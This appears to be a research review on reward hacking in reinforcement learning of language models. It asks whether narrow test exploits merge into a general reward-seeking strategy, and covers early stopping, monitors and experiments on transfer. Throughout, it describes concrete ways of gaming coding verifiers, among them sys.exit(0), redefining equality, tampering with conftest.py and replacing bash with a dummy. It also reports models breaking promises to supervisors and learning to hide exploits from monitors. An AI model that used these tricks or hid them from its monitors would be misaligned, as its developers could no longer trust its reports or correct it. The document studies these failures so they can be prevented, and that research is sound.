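$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}} = \Theta\left(\frac{1}{\gamma_{\text{eff}}}\,\log\frac{\lVert\theta_{\text{mem}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta_{\text{post}}\rVert^2}\right)$$

T_mem is the first step at which training accuracy exceeds 99%, and T_grok is the first step at which validation accuracy does. θ stands for all the network's weights. ‖θ_mem‖² is the sum of their squares when the network has just memorized its data, and ‖θ_post‖² is the same sum after it has generalized. The effective contraction rate, γ_eff, is the fraction by which this sum shrinks at each step. Θ means the two sides agree up to a constant factor.

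The law follows from the update rule of AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, each step computes

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\,u_t$$

where u_t is a rescaled average of recent gradients. Once the network fits its data, the gradients are small and the first term dominates, so every weight shrinks by a fraction ηλ per step. The time this takes grows with the logarithm of how much the weights have to shrink.

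In the main experiments, on addition modulo 97, the learning rate η was 0.001 and the weight decay coefficient λ was 1, so decay removed 0.1% of each weight per step. In one set of seven runs, the sum of the squared weights averaged 4,297 at memorization and 307 after generalization, so the weights shrank by a factor of about 3.7. Decay alone would take ln(3.74)/0.001, or about 1,320 steps, to shrink them that much. The networks generalized about 950 steps after memorizing.

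The sum of squared weights shrank by about 0.14% per step. The paper compares this with ηλ = 0.1% and attributes the difference to AdamW's gradient rescaling. But shrinking every weight by 0.1% reduces the sum of squares by about 0.2%, so the gradients probably slowed the shrinkage. The law doesn't specify the constant factor, so this correction doesn't contradict it, but predictions from it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

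The researchers also varied weight decay. All ten runs generalized at each value from 0.1 to 1, after an average of 12,700 steps at 0.1 and 2,100 at 1. None did at 5, because decay overwhelmed learning from the start. At 0.01 and below, no run generalized within 15,000 steps. The paper interprets this as a sign that there was no difference in norm to drive generalization. However, the law predicts a delay about ten times longer at 0.01 than at 0.1, or more than 100,000 steps, so the runs may have been too short.

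Lowering the learning rate delayed generalization more than the law's simplest form predicts. Cutting the rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 increased the average time to generalize 57-fold, from 1,760 steps to 100,350. The law could therefore underestimate this time at the much smaller rates used for language models.

### The same clock in reinforcement learning

The time constant 1/(ηλ) is the number of steps after which weight decay alone would cut the weights to 37% of their starting size. It is 1,000 steps for the addition networks.

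Sun and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0000005 in their puzzle experiments and did not list a weight decay. If we assume it was 0.1, the time constant of weight decay is 20 million steps. Their runs took about three days per 1,000 steps, so 20 million steps would take more than 160 years.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* used the same learning rate and reported a weight decay of 0.01, so no assumption is needed. *CoRe-Code* (2026), which trained pairs of coding agents, and *PACE* (2026), which trained a model on text and images, also published both their learning rate and weight decay. Deng and colleagues published both too, and their learning rate was much higher. The table shows how much weight decay alone would shrink the weights over each run.

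| Training run | Learning rate | Weight decay | Time constant (steps) | Run length (steps) | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 97, until it grokked | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 | about 1,840 | 84% |
| *Manufactoria* puzzles | 0.0000005 | 0.1 (assumed) | 20 million | 1,000 | 0.005% |
| Mathematics, 8 billion parameters | 0.0000005 | 0.01 | 200 million | 7,400 | 0.004% |
| Coding agents | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 100 million | 150 | 0.00015% |
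| Text and images | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 10 million | 2,000 | at most 0.02% |
| Exploitable coding problems | 0.00007 | 0.1 | 143,000 | about 230 on average | at most 0.2% |

The last two values are upper limits because the learning rate fell during those runs. In the last row, Deng and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model and leaves the original weights fixed. Weight decay therefore shrinks the added matrices, which moves the model back towards its original state rather than towards a network with smaller weights.

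Even longer runs have too few steps for weight decay to merge exploits. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) reports runs of up to 12,000 updates, and DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. Larger batches don't help, because weight decay acts once per step however many rollouts the step uses. If only weight decay could merge exploits, the argument for consolidation would fail for all of these runs.

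But a model's behaviour can change a lot while its weights barely move. With a learning rate of 0.0000005, AdamW typically moves a weight by at most about 0.0005 in 1,000 steps. In a run of that size, Sun and colleagues' model went from solving almost none of its puzzles to nearly all of them. Short training therefore rules out slow clean-up by weight decay, but not consolidation driven by reward.

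One very long training run gives some evidence against late jumps. *The Art of Scaling* fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems during the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the curve closely predicted the pass rate over the next 50,000. A late jump across all problems, like the one in the division experiment, would have made the prediction fail. The average could still hide jumps on particular kinds of problem, and the experiment was not about exploits.

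### Why a pretrained model may not have to wait

Networks that grok usually start from random weights and have to learn a representation of the data. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) found in *Let Me Grok for You* that a better starting representation can remove the delay before they generalize. Their method, GrokTransfer, first trains a small, weak model on the task until it does moderately well on new examples. It then copies that model's embedding, the table that turns each input symbol into a list of numbers. The larger model starts with this table multiplied by a random matrix that gives it the right width, and training then updates both the table and the matrix.

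On modular addition, the larger model then improved on new sums almost as soon as it fitted the training sums. The researchers also proved that the delay disappears in a simpler task, where each input has 80,000 numbers. The first two are +1 or −1, the rest are faint noise, and the right answer is the product of the first two. On its own, a network with 2,048 hidden neurons fitted its 400 training examples by the fifth pass but began to generalize only around the eightieth. A weak model with three neurons can't exceed 75% accuracy, because a perfect solution needs four. But it learns which two numbers matter, and the larger model can start from what the weak model learned.

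The weak model also generalized only after a delay, with a jump at around pass 100. GrokTransfer therefore moves the delay to a model that takes less compute to train. Pretraining might do the same for reinforcement learning, since a language model has already learned to read code, tests and error messages before its first rollout.

How widely this applies depends on whether the earlier learning fits the new task. In another experiment on modular addition, Xu and colleagues represented the numbers with waves like those in the rotation circuit, and the network memorized and generalized at the same time. When they used general-purpose embeddings from an OpenAI language model, the network still grokked. Writing the numbers in binary removed the sharp jump for addition but not for multiplication.

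So features suited to the operation shortened the delay, but general knowledge of numbers did not. General knowledge of code may likewise be less useful to a model than knowledge of how scoring programs fail. Unlike pretraining, GrokTransfer also learned its features from the same task and training data as the larger model. The result is good evidence that a general solution doesn't always require a long delay, but much weaker evidence that a language model can learn a general exploiting strategy without one, because the experiments used small networks, synthetic tasks and supervised training.

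### How soon exploits take over

*SimHack*, by Deng and colleagues, provides the largest set of measurements of how quickly exploits spread. Its 325 runs cover 33 training recipes, 75,399 steps and more than 19 million rollouts, with two Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In 305 runs, the model could write the function that tested its own program. In the other 20, the verifier also accepted programs that passed only the examples in the prompt.

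Onset is the first step where exploits make up half of the rollouts, or the run's last step if they never do. In the larger set of runs, Deng and colleagues also count a rollout as an exploit when the program is correct but the model has weakened the tests.

Deng and colleagues' simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct program, an exploit, and any other output for each prompt. At every simulated step, it draws rollouts, compares their rewards, and adjusts the probabilities on that prompt and on others. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model with one recipe, then predicted the median onset for the larger model with each of eight recipes, with an average error of 11.3%. Estimating the same medians from five real runs of each recipe gave an error of 23.5%, so chance has a large effect on the timing.

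Onset could come at an earlier step when the model wrote 32 or 64 rollouts per prompt instead of 16, as the sampling odds suggest. But each step then used two or four times as many rollouts, so the model did not necessarily need fewer in total.

The learning rate also mattered, though for the larger model the published numbers show the direction only indirectly. At a rate of 0.00003 instead of the usual 0.00007, both the simulator and the five-run estimate had an error of exactly zero. We would expect this if exploits never reached half of the rollouts and every run's onset was recorded as its last step. The lower rate probably delayed onset past the end of training.

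Presenting easy problems first led to earlier onset than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard problems for late in training, when correct programs are rare and compete less with exploits. They then used the simulator to choose four hand-designed orders of the same problems. In real runs, onset came 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four baselines: random, easy first, exploit-prone first and exploit-prone last. Before onset, the models also wrote correct programs without exploits 4.7% more often in relative terms.

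A delay of this size nearly doubles the number of steps before exploits dominate. If onset moved from step 150 to step 295, for example, a run of 250 steps would end before exploits dominated, but a run of 1,000 would not. The result also covers only how one known exploit per environment becomes common. We can't infer from it whether a different order would delay the merging of several exploits, and an order that keeps exploits rare for longer could still give a general strategy time to form.

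### Stopping on the wrong measure

If the harm depends on how long training runs, developers could try to stop before it occurs. Early stopping is a standard way to do this in supervised learning. The developer sets aside some examples, periodically measures the error on them, stops training when that error begins to rise, and keeps the weights from the point where it was lowest.

In the division experiment, an ordinary early-stopping rule would have prevented grokking by ending the run during the long plateau in validation accuracy, before the model learned the useful general solution. When the general solution is an exploit of a flawed reward, early stopping is meant to keep the model from learning it.

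Choosing a measure for early stopping is harder in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning. Testing on held-out prompts keeps memorized answers from raising the score, and *The Art of Scaling* tested on held-out problems every 100 steps. But if the same flawed verifier scores those prompts, a program that calls `sys.exit(0)` instead of solving the problem passes there too. The held-out score then rises with the training score, so a rule that stops training when the held-out score falls never takes effect.

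In a run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), keeping the checkpoint with the highest training score would have meant keeping a worse model. The reward favoured behaviour that looks like good work, such as grounding answers in sources, and the developers separately measured how often the final answer was exactly right. At step 500, an average of 26.8% of answers were right. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but the share of right answers had fallen to 19.9%.

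Researchers studied this pattern before reasoning models became common. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to 2023 work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton on reward models, which are networks trained to predict human preferences. They found that optimizing against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the score from a more accurate one, an effect called over-optimization. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, the gap between the two scores grows predictably with the strength of optimization.

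The effect also occurs without training, in best-of-n sampling, where a model generates n outputs and the one with the highest reward-model score is used. Suppose that one output in 1,000 is an exploit and that it scores higher than any honest answer. With n = 10, the chosen output is an exploit about 1% of the time, and otherwise it is the highest-scoring of ten honest answers. The share of exploits rises to about 10% with n = 100 and 63% with n = 1,000. As n increases, quality therefore improves at first and then falls, while the reward model's score keeps rising.

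### Stopping on an independent measure

A measure can reveal the turning point if its errors differ from the reward's. For coding tasks, it could be a larger set of hidden tests, a protected copy of the original tests, or a person's review of a sample of programs. In Deng and colleagues' runs, the full set of original tests could serve as this measure, because a program that passed only the model's own test function still failed them.

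A monitor for reward exploits works better as a stopping criterion than as part of the reward. Deng and colleagues warn that including a monitor in the reward can train models to hide their exploits from it. A monitor used only for stopping sends no gradient to the model. Developers use it only to select a checkpoint, and a run of 7,400 steps tested every 100 steps has just 74 of them, so selection has little chance to favor hidden exploits. That chance grows if developers restart training many times with new settings until a run passes the monitor.

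Newer stopping rules rely on detecting exploits directly. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stops training when a detector flags reward hacking. With Llama2-7B and a standard reward model, this produced responses that GPT-4 judged better than those produced with a KL penalty. The paper's explanation is that the penalty restricts what the model can learn throughout the run, whereas early stopping doesn't restrict learning before exploits appear. Deng and colleagues' comparison of correct programs before onset is similar, because it treats each run as if it had stopped when exploits reached half of the rollouts.

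A threshold of half is late for prevention, and 100 steps can be a long gap between tests. Prime Intellect's most common planted keyword took only 18 steps to reach half of the stories. A rule that checks every batch could trigger much sooner. An exploit with a 1% rate has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in a batch of 256 rollouts, but the rule will catch it only if the detector recognizes it.

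Stopping early can also protect ordinary performance. On one set of *Manufactoria* puzzles, Sun and colleagues' model learned the solution and then collapsed as training continued. They recommend stabilizing training or stopping once the solution is established.

### What remains in the model

A general exploit strategy may have begun to form even if training stops before exploits become common. At pass 9,000, the addition network trained by Nanda and colleagues looked like a pure memorizer but already contained much of the general circuit. If exploits merge into a general strategy in a similar way, returning to the last checkpoint with a low exploit rate may keep most of that strategy. Earlier signs, such as an increase in reasoning about exploits before the exploits themselves increase, would be better triggers for stopping.

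At the reinforcement learning settings in the table, weight decay would remove almost nothing during a run, so there would be no final clean-up like the one in the addition network. A model that had started to consolidate would therefore probably keep its old exploits alongside the new strategy, whether or not training stopped early. Weight decay would be just as slow to remove a half-formed strategy that the model no longer used.

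Stopping early still helps if the model rarely uses the strategy that exploits the flawed reward. Further reward would have taught the model to use it more often and more skilfully, and without that training the deployed model may seldom use it. This protection lasts until someone trains the model again.

### Several short runs or one long one

Developers often train a model in several rounds, and the steps add up if each round starts from the weights of the last. Even over all the rounds, weight decay has a negligible effect. At the settings in *The Art of Scaling*, reaching one time constant would take about 27,000 runs of 7,400 steps.

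For reward, the total can be large. Recall that the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β scales the probability of an output with reward r by e^(r/β). If developers replace the reference with the newly trained model after each round, and each round reaches its best policy, then n rounds give

$$\pi_n(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{nr/\beta}$$

If each round of training uses the previous round's model as the reference for the penalty, n rounds have the same effect as one round with a penalty n times weaker. Suppose that an exploit earns 1, an honest answer earns 0.9, the penalty coefficient β is 0.5, and there is one exploit for every 1,000 honest answers. One round multiplies the ratio of exploits to honest answers by only 1.22, but thirty rounds multiply it by about 400, and exploits then make up 29% of the combined total. Each round looks safe when compared with the one before.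 Keeping the original model as the reference would prevent this build-up.

The same arithmetic applies to a general strategy if each round brings new verifiers on which the strategy earns more reward than the stored exploits do. Repeated rounds could then favour consolidation more than a single long run on a fixed set of environments would, because the stored exploits keep working in that run. A new round usually also raises the learning rate again, which helped networks replace old features in work by Lyle and colleagues.

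New training rounds can also repair the reward. Wang and colleagues describe work in which developers repeatedly retrained the reward model on fresh human feedback. This slowed over-optimization, but the gains shrank with each repetition. It is still unclear how several rounds together affect exploits, because most experiments on how exploits spread follow a single run.

A low exploit rate at the end of one round also does not reliably predict a low rate in the next. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* similarly found that the model that scored best on ordinary skills before reinforcement learning was not always the best one to start from. Restarting from the original weights avoids carrying over a partly learned exploit. However, fine-tuning the new model on the old one's outputs can still pass on exploits, as in the experiments of Khalifa and colleagues.

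## Experiments on whether exploits merge during reinforcement learning

The exploit rate will rise during training whether a model collects ten separate tricks or learns to analyse verifiers, so a rising rate can't show whether exploits have merged. Four kinds of evidence would suggest that they have.

- The model succeeds with kinds of exploit that no training environment allowed. The hole itself has to be new, because a new problem with an old hole only tests an old trick.
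- When the scoring changes, the model moves to whatever the new scoring accepts, even if training never rewarded it before.
- Exploits that have no code in common depend on one mechanism inside the network, so disabling it weakens all of them.
- The model relies less on its old exploits, just as the addition network of Nanda and colleagues lost its memorized sums in the last stage of training.

A model with separate exploits can also show each of these to some degree. An old exploit may happen to fit a new verifier. If a model loses two of its three exploits, it will use the third more. All coding exploits draw on knowledge of Python, so damage to that knowledge weakens them together. A model also stops using old exploits when it finds a single better one.

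### Training on many different holes

Earlier experiments mostly had one to three exploits that worked on every problem. Yudelson and Ivanov wanted conditions in which memorizing exploits would not be enough, so they combined existing coding environments with new ones that required more than a handful of distinct exploits. In one new environment, different problems ran their tests in different ways, so that no single exploit would work on all of them. If varied flaws favour reward-seeking, as the toy model in *Physics of RL* predicts, reward-seeking should have had a good chance of emerging in this setup.

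The models found a wide range of exploits. They skipped tests by changing the test program's configuration, and they put fake versions of libraries where Python would load them first. When asked for a compression algorithm, they saved the uncompressed data in a file, returned a short string in its place, and had the decompressor read the file. GPT-OSS usually thought about the problem, wrote something like "let's cheat", and then considered at length how to do it. Yudelson and Ivanov never saw Kimi announce that it would cheat.

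They then tested the models on environments held out of training, including *School of Reward Hacks*, whose tasks state an exploitable scoring rule, and *ImpossibleBench*, whose tests contradict the instructions. The trained models attempted exploits much more often than the untrained ones, and succeeded more often.

Another held-out environment tested whether a model would use more processors than it was allowed in order to speed up a calculation. Exploitation rose steadily during training, mainly through a method the researchers had not expected: the model did long calculations in advance and reused the results while the timer ran. The models had learned in training to prepare answers before a timer started, so they could have succeeded here without learning a new kind of exploit.

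In other environments, the models missed exploits that seemed obvious to the researchers. In a maze environment, the model could have searched the file system for the scoring function, but it often didn't look very hard. The few times it did search, it exploited the function successfully. In a number-guessing environment, both models rarely explored enough to find the most highly rewarded action, though they took it once they found it. In the transcripts, a model often tried the first exploit it thought of and then stopped, sometimes after misjudging what the environment rewarded.

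Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned a wide range of exploits and a weak drive to use them, but no general drive to get reward. A general drive should have produced fairly even gains wherever a score could be gamed, and the gains were uneven. That inference is reasonable, though a general strategy with a weak search step would also produce uneven gains. They suggest that a slight length penalty during training may have discouraged exploration.

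Their other caveats concern the training. Nearly all the environments involved software engineering, and they may not have been varied enough. The runs may have been too short or poorly tuned, and the researchers did few repetitions with other random seeds or settings. Kimi was harder to train than GPT-OSS. Late in its run, GPT-OSS began producing random tokens in a small share of rollouts, and the researchers discarded that part of the run. They can't rule out that a longer or better-tuned run would have produced a more consistent reward-seeker.

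One of the exploits could have been mistaken for consolidation if training had continued. In the environment that was supposed to have no universal exploit, every test was a command that signalled success with exit code 0. Both models learned to replace the programs that run the tests, such as bash or Python, with a dummy that always exits with code 0. This worked on every problem. It didn't become the dominant exploit, though Yudelson and Ivanov think it might have in a longer run.

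If replacing bash had become the dominant exploit, the older exploits would have fallen out of use. But a model that replaces bash every time no longer has to work out what any test checks, so this would be a broader version of `sys.exit(0)` rather than a general strategy for exploiting tests. One possible reason it stayed in the minority is that it earned no extra reward on problems where the usual exploits already passed.

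In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained the smaller model gpt-oss-20b on some of the same environments and also found uneven transfer. The exploit rate rose from 3% to 38% on the *ImpossibleBench* tasks made from short programming problems, but only slightly on those made from repairs to real software and on *School of Reward Hacks*.

They also trained versions of the model that had first learned a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. These versions still learned to exploit the coding tasks, but on *School of Reward Hacks*, where each task is a single text exchange, they exploited about half as often as the model without a constitution. The rule thus had more effect on the text tasks than on the coding tasks, which fits habits tied to particular contexts better than one strategy applied everywhere.

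### Exploit types the model has never seen

A model may be able to solve the new problems in *ImpossibleBench* with exploits it already knows. EleutherAI built a dataset that lets researchers hold out whole types of exploit. It has about 750 coding problems and 26 exploit types. Each exploit type has a verifier with the corresponding flaw, and a secure verifier checks whether the program really works. The problem descriptions contain hints, presented as specifications, logs or error messages, from which a model could in principle deduce the exploit.

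The reinforcement learning runs on this dataset ended before transfer could be tested. In a typical run with Qwen 3, measured exploitation grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Even that measure overstated exploitation, because it also counted honest attempts with bugs that the weak verifier missed. EleutherAI therefore switched to supervised fine-tuning, training models on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and testing them on the other 13 types.

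| Model after fine-tuning | Exploits found when told to look | Exploits used when not told |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | about 35% | about 25% |
| Qwen 3 32B | about 35% | under 5% |

The two models were about equally able to find unfamiliar exploits, but only GPT-OSS used them much without being asked. Fine-tuning mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find when told to look. In a few cases, such as replacing a function with a mock version, they could find the exploit only after fine-tuning.

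The addition network had to build a circuit for addition from scratch, whereas these language models already had some general ability to find flaws in a verifier, at least with a hint. Training mainly changed how readily they used it. Such a model could therefore start to exploit flaws in general without first merging its narrow exploits.

In a later experiment, EleutherAI tracked how exploiting spread to untrained exploit types during supervised training of GPT-OSS-20b. It enlarged the dataset to 1,200 problems, trained on 14 exploit types and tested on 10 others. The model produced no exploits of four of the test types until checkpoint 25. The types that appeared late were generally more complicated.

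| Checkpoint | All ten untrained types | The four slowest types |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0% |
| 15 | 0.45% | 0% |
| 25 | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 4.0% |
| 76 | 35% | 33% |
| 100 | 44% | 39% |
| 228 | 61% | 44% |

By checkpoint 76, the slow types had nearly caught up, even though they require different code. A general tendency to exploit many types would explain this better than the model learning each of the ten separately. If the checkpoint numbers count training steps, the model was only about halfway through its first pass over the data, so exploitation spread to new types without many repetitions of the old ones.

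EleutherAI says that the trained and tested exploits did not overlap, but its list of training settings describes the 611 training problems as the test split. If that description is correct, the table shows ordinary learning, not transfer. The experiment also used no rewards, because it trained the model on finished examples.

Some evidence of transfer also comes from reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues found that training on one exploit increased the use of another, although the untrained models already used the second one occasionally. Liu and colleagues found that training on historical rules in simulated regulations also carried over to invented ones. Training directly on one invented set was a weak comparison, since it found fewer loopholes (52%) than best-of-n sampling (61%). The best checkpoint trained on historical rules found more than either, though selecting the best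 checkpoint inflates that result.

### What a model can explain before it exploits

Beigi and colleagues looked for a general ability that forms before exploits become common. They call it PRIME, after the title of their paper. In their main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct with GRPO on about 3,200 programming problems with weak tests. A program could exploit these tests in three ways: by redefining equality, calling `sys.exit`, or tampering with `conftest.py`, a file that the test program loads before running the tests. The reward was the share of the weak tests that a program passed. A rollout counted as an exploit if it scored at least 0.8 on the weak tests and less than 0.1 on the complete tests.

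At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model the same set of problems with finished solutions. They asked whether each solution solved the task, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and whether there was a concrete mechanism by which it could pass while failing the task. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. Each ability, and then exploiting itself, crossed a threshold of 0.25 at a different time.

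| What crossed the threshold | Training step |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a solution is correct | about 27 |
| Predicting whether the weak tests accept it | about 47 |
| Explaining how an exploit works | about 103 |
| Exploiting, sustained over two evaluations | about 164 |

The answers also helped predict later behaviour. Beigi and colleagues scored each checkpoint by the share of example exploits for which the model did well on all three questions. Among checkpoints that exploited in fewer than 5% of rollouts, the exploit rate 20 steps later was 5% for those with low scores and 37% for those with high scores. Two models with similarly low exploit rates can therefore be at quite different points in learning to exploit.

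The model's reasoning about the exploits also changed. At step 40, it treated 82% of the example exploits as correct solutions. By step 200, it did so for 14% and acknowledged that 74% were wrong. EleutherAI saw a similar change from exploits that looked accidental to ones that looked deliberate. In both cases, some exploits appeared before the model understood them, which is a premise of the argument for consolidation.

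However, the model can infer from the third question that there may be a gap between passing and solving, and the solution it is given already contains the exploit. Explaining a known exploit is much easier than finding an unknown one. The ability also doesn't determine how often the model exploits. In a comparison across models, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored highest, at 0.82, but exploited in 48% of rollouts, while the main model scored 0.78 and exploited in 65%.

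#### Closing the holes

At about step 180, when 40% of rollouts were exploits, Beigi and colleagues made copies of the model and changed the reward for each copy without telling it. In each of three copies, they blocked two of the exploits and left a different one working. Within 60 steps, each of these copies had switched to the exploit that still worked. In the copies where they still worked, redefined equality reached 61% of rollouts, `conftest.py` 54%, and `sys.exit` 49%. The copies' ability to explain the remaining exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before their use of it did.

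This is retargeting, but a model that had learned three separate exploits would retarget in the same way. Another copy was trained with all three holes closed, but no copy encountered a fourth kind of hole, which would help distinguish a merged exploit from three separate ones.

The researchers trained another copy on the complete tests. Exploiting fell from 40% to 6% of rollouts within 20 steps and then to 3%, while the score for explaining exploits stayed at about 0.73. After 80 steps, the researchers restored the flawed tests, and exploiting returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. They interpret this as a sign that accurate rewards suppress the use of exploits without removing the ability to exploit.

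Exploits left over from before could explain the fast return, even if the model had gained no deeper understanding of verifiers. In the single-logit calculation used earlier for GRPO, a behaviour takes about 9 units of time to grow from 3% to 25%, and about 61 to grow from 0.1% to 25%. If exploits started at around 0.1% in the original run, the higher starting rate alone would make the second rise about seven times as fast, close to the observed factor of 7.5.

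A copy that received random rewards lost most of the ability, its score falling from 0.74 to about 0.15 in 70 steps. The scores of copies with consistent rewards hardly changed. Accurate tests presumably still reward a model for identifying which programs are correct and which will pass. So repairing a verifier may preserve much of what a general strategy would need, even though it stops the exploits.

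#### Removing directions inside the network

Beigi and colleagues also looked for the three abilities in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. For each ability, they subtracted the average activations for poorly graded answers from the average for highly graded ones. The difference is a direction, and activations that extend further along it indicate a stronger presence of the ability.

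These directions applied across exploit types. They ranked a high-scoring example above a low-scoring one in 85 to 90% of comparisons when the researchers included all types, and in 81 to 86% when they left some out. Chance would give 50%. Exploits with little code in common therefore share something in the network, at least when the model is judging finished solutions.

Next, they removed all three directions from the activations while the model wrote programs, and exploiting fell by 26 percentage points. Accuracy on coding problems without an evaluator fell only from 61% to 59%, so the intervention had not simply damaged the model's ability to program. Removing a direction associated with coding success cut this accuracy to 44%.

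This is the most direct evidence so far for a shared mechanism, but the effect isn't specific to exploits. Removing the directions also reduced the number of honest programs that passed the weak tests but only some of the complete ones, and more programs failed outright. The directions seem to be involved in trying to pass the tests in general. A good deal of exploiting also remained after they were removed. If a shared mechanism had replaced the separate exploits, removing it should have left very little.

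### Changing what the model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, tests for a general tendency to seek reward without using exploits. It changes what a model believes its grader rewards, then checks whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

The researchers make two copies of a model and fine-tune each on thousands of invented documents, such as articles, memos and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then write programs for prompts that mention neither. If f is the use of comprehensions, ¬f the use of loops, G the grader and D the opposing party, the measure is

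$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of programs and the second in 20%, the gap is 70 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would have a negative gap. The opposing party matters because a model that learns only the grader's preference may infer that users share it, as models did in early tests without an opposing party.

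Højmark and colleagues measured the shift towards the grader during the o3 run as an average over 14 coding evaluations. They tested four checkpoints, with 36 fine-tuned versions of each. Gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. The shift towards the grader was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on two of the four evaluations that the researchers examined most closely.

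They also used documents about honesty. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then can't complete its task without it. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

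A closer test of consolidation used two models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit coding tasks by modifying the test files. Redwood had started from the same two open-weight models as Yudelson and Ivanov. The exploit training raised the average gap on comprehensions from 33 to 86 points for GPT-OSS and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi. Redwood's researchers had independently formed the impression that GPT-OSS learned to seek reward faster than Kimi and reasoned about it more openly.

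The invented documents never mention an exploit, and knowing how to edit test files would not help a model choose between a loop and a comprehension. Højmark and colleagues therefore conclude that the models had learned a broad tendency to satisfy the grader. Among these experiments, this is the strongest evidence against the view that models learn only a collection of separate exploits. But the method gives the model the grader's preference, so it tests whether the model will act on that knowledge, not whether it can acquire the knowledge by studying a verifier.

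The measurement may also be unreliable. To check it, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measurement identified the right party on short Python tasks, but on three other evaluations the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. A small gap could also mean that the documents failed to change the model's beliefs, which makes the weak result for Kimi harder to interpret. The o3 trend also comes from a single training run.

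The late o3 checkpoint would also work out what was rewarded when doing so took some effort. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even ones, and the model returns 4. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* varies this kind of conflict. Over training, the model became more likely to follow hints labelled "score" or "grade" as well as "reward", but it ignored those labelled "cost" or "loss". When the hint was written in Brainfuck, an almost unreadable programming language, the late checkpoint decoded it by reasoning alone and followed it.

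The behaviour depends on what the label means, since a fixed response to one word would not produce this pattern. The model will also do difficult work to satisfy the label. But the hint was in the prompt, so the model didn't have to start looking for a flaw on its own.

### Which designs can tell a toolkit from a merged mechanism

None of the experiments covers all four kinds of evidence.

| Experiment | New kinds of exploit | Change in scoring | Shared mechanism | Old exploits replaced |
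|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Some success, uneven | Not tested | Not tested | Not seen |
| EleutherAI | Success, after supervised training | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Beigi and colleagues | Not tested | Moved to another known exploit | Partial | Only when blocked |
| Højmark and colleagues | Not tested | Followed new preferences | Not tested | Not tested |

The results conflict less than they seem to, because a general exploiting strategy requires both a tendency to satisfy whatever does the scoring and the ability to find out what that is. In Højmark and colleagues' experiment, GPT-OSS developed a much stronger tendency to satisfy its grader. Yudelson and Ivanov's models took the best-rewarded action once they had found it, but they searched poorly. Fine-tuned Qwen showed the opposite pattern. It could find unfamiliar exploits when told to look, but seldom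 did so otherwise.

Reinforcement learning may therefore generalize a model's readiness to satisfy the scoring well before it generalizes the search for exploits. This is plausible because the readiness earns reward in every environment with a flaw, whereas a long search earns reward only where the familiar exploits fail, and it requires extra text. A model could then behave as a general reward-seeker when the scoring is obvious but rely on a set of learned tricks when it isn't. But the results come from different models and training runs, so no single model has yet shown this combination under all the tests.

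### Whether any run shows a delay and then a switch

In the closest match to grokking, Beigi and colleagues found that the ability to explain exploits rose about 60 steps before exploiting became common. The addition network similarly built its general circuit before its test accuracy rose, but it had already fitted its training data by then. The coding model was still learning to earn its reward, and its pass rate on the weak tests eventually reached 86%. Exploiting became more common because it earned more reward, so the increase didn't require any training pressure that continues after a perfect score.

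The other experiments show gradual change or can't show when the change happened. Exploiting in the processor environment rose steadily. The four checkpoints of o3 show a trend but are too few to locate a jump. Deng and colleagues recorded many sharp rises, but their simulator tracks only how common exploits are, not which kinds the model could find. Nobody trained a model until its exploits passed every time, then kept training it for long afterwards while testing it on new kinds of loophole.

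EleutherAI's dataset has most of what such an experiment needs. Researchers could train GPT-OSS by reinforcement learning on half of the exploit types, continue long after those exploits always pass, and regularly test it on the other half. If exploits merge as memorized sums did, success on the untrained types should stay low long after the reward has saturated and then rise. If reward drives the change, success should rise while the reward is still increasing and level off once it saturates, until someone adds an environment in which the old exploits fail.
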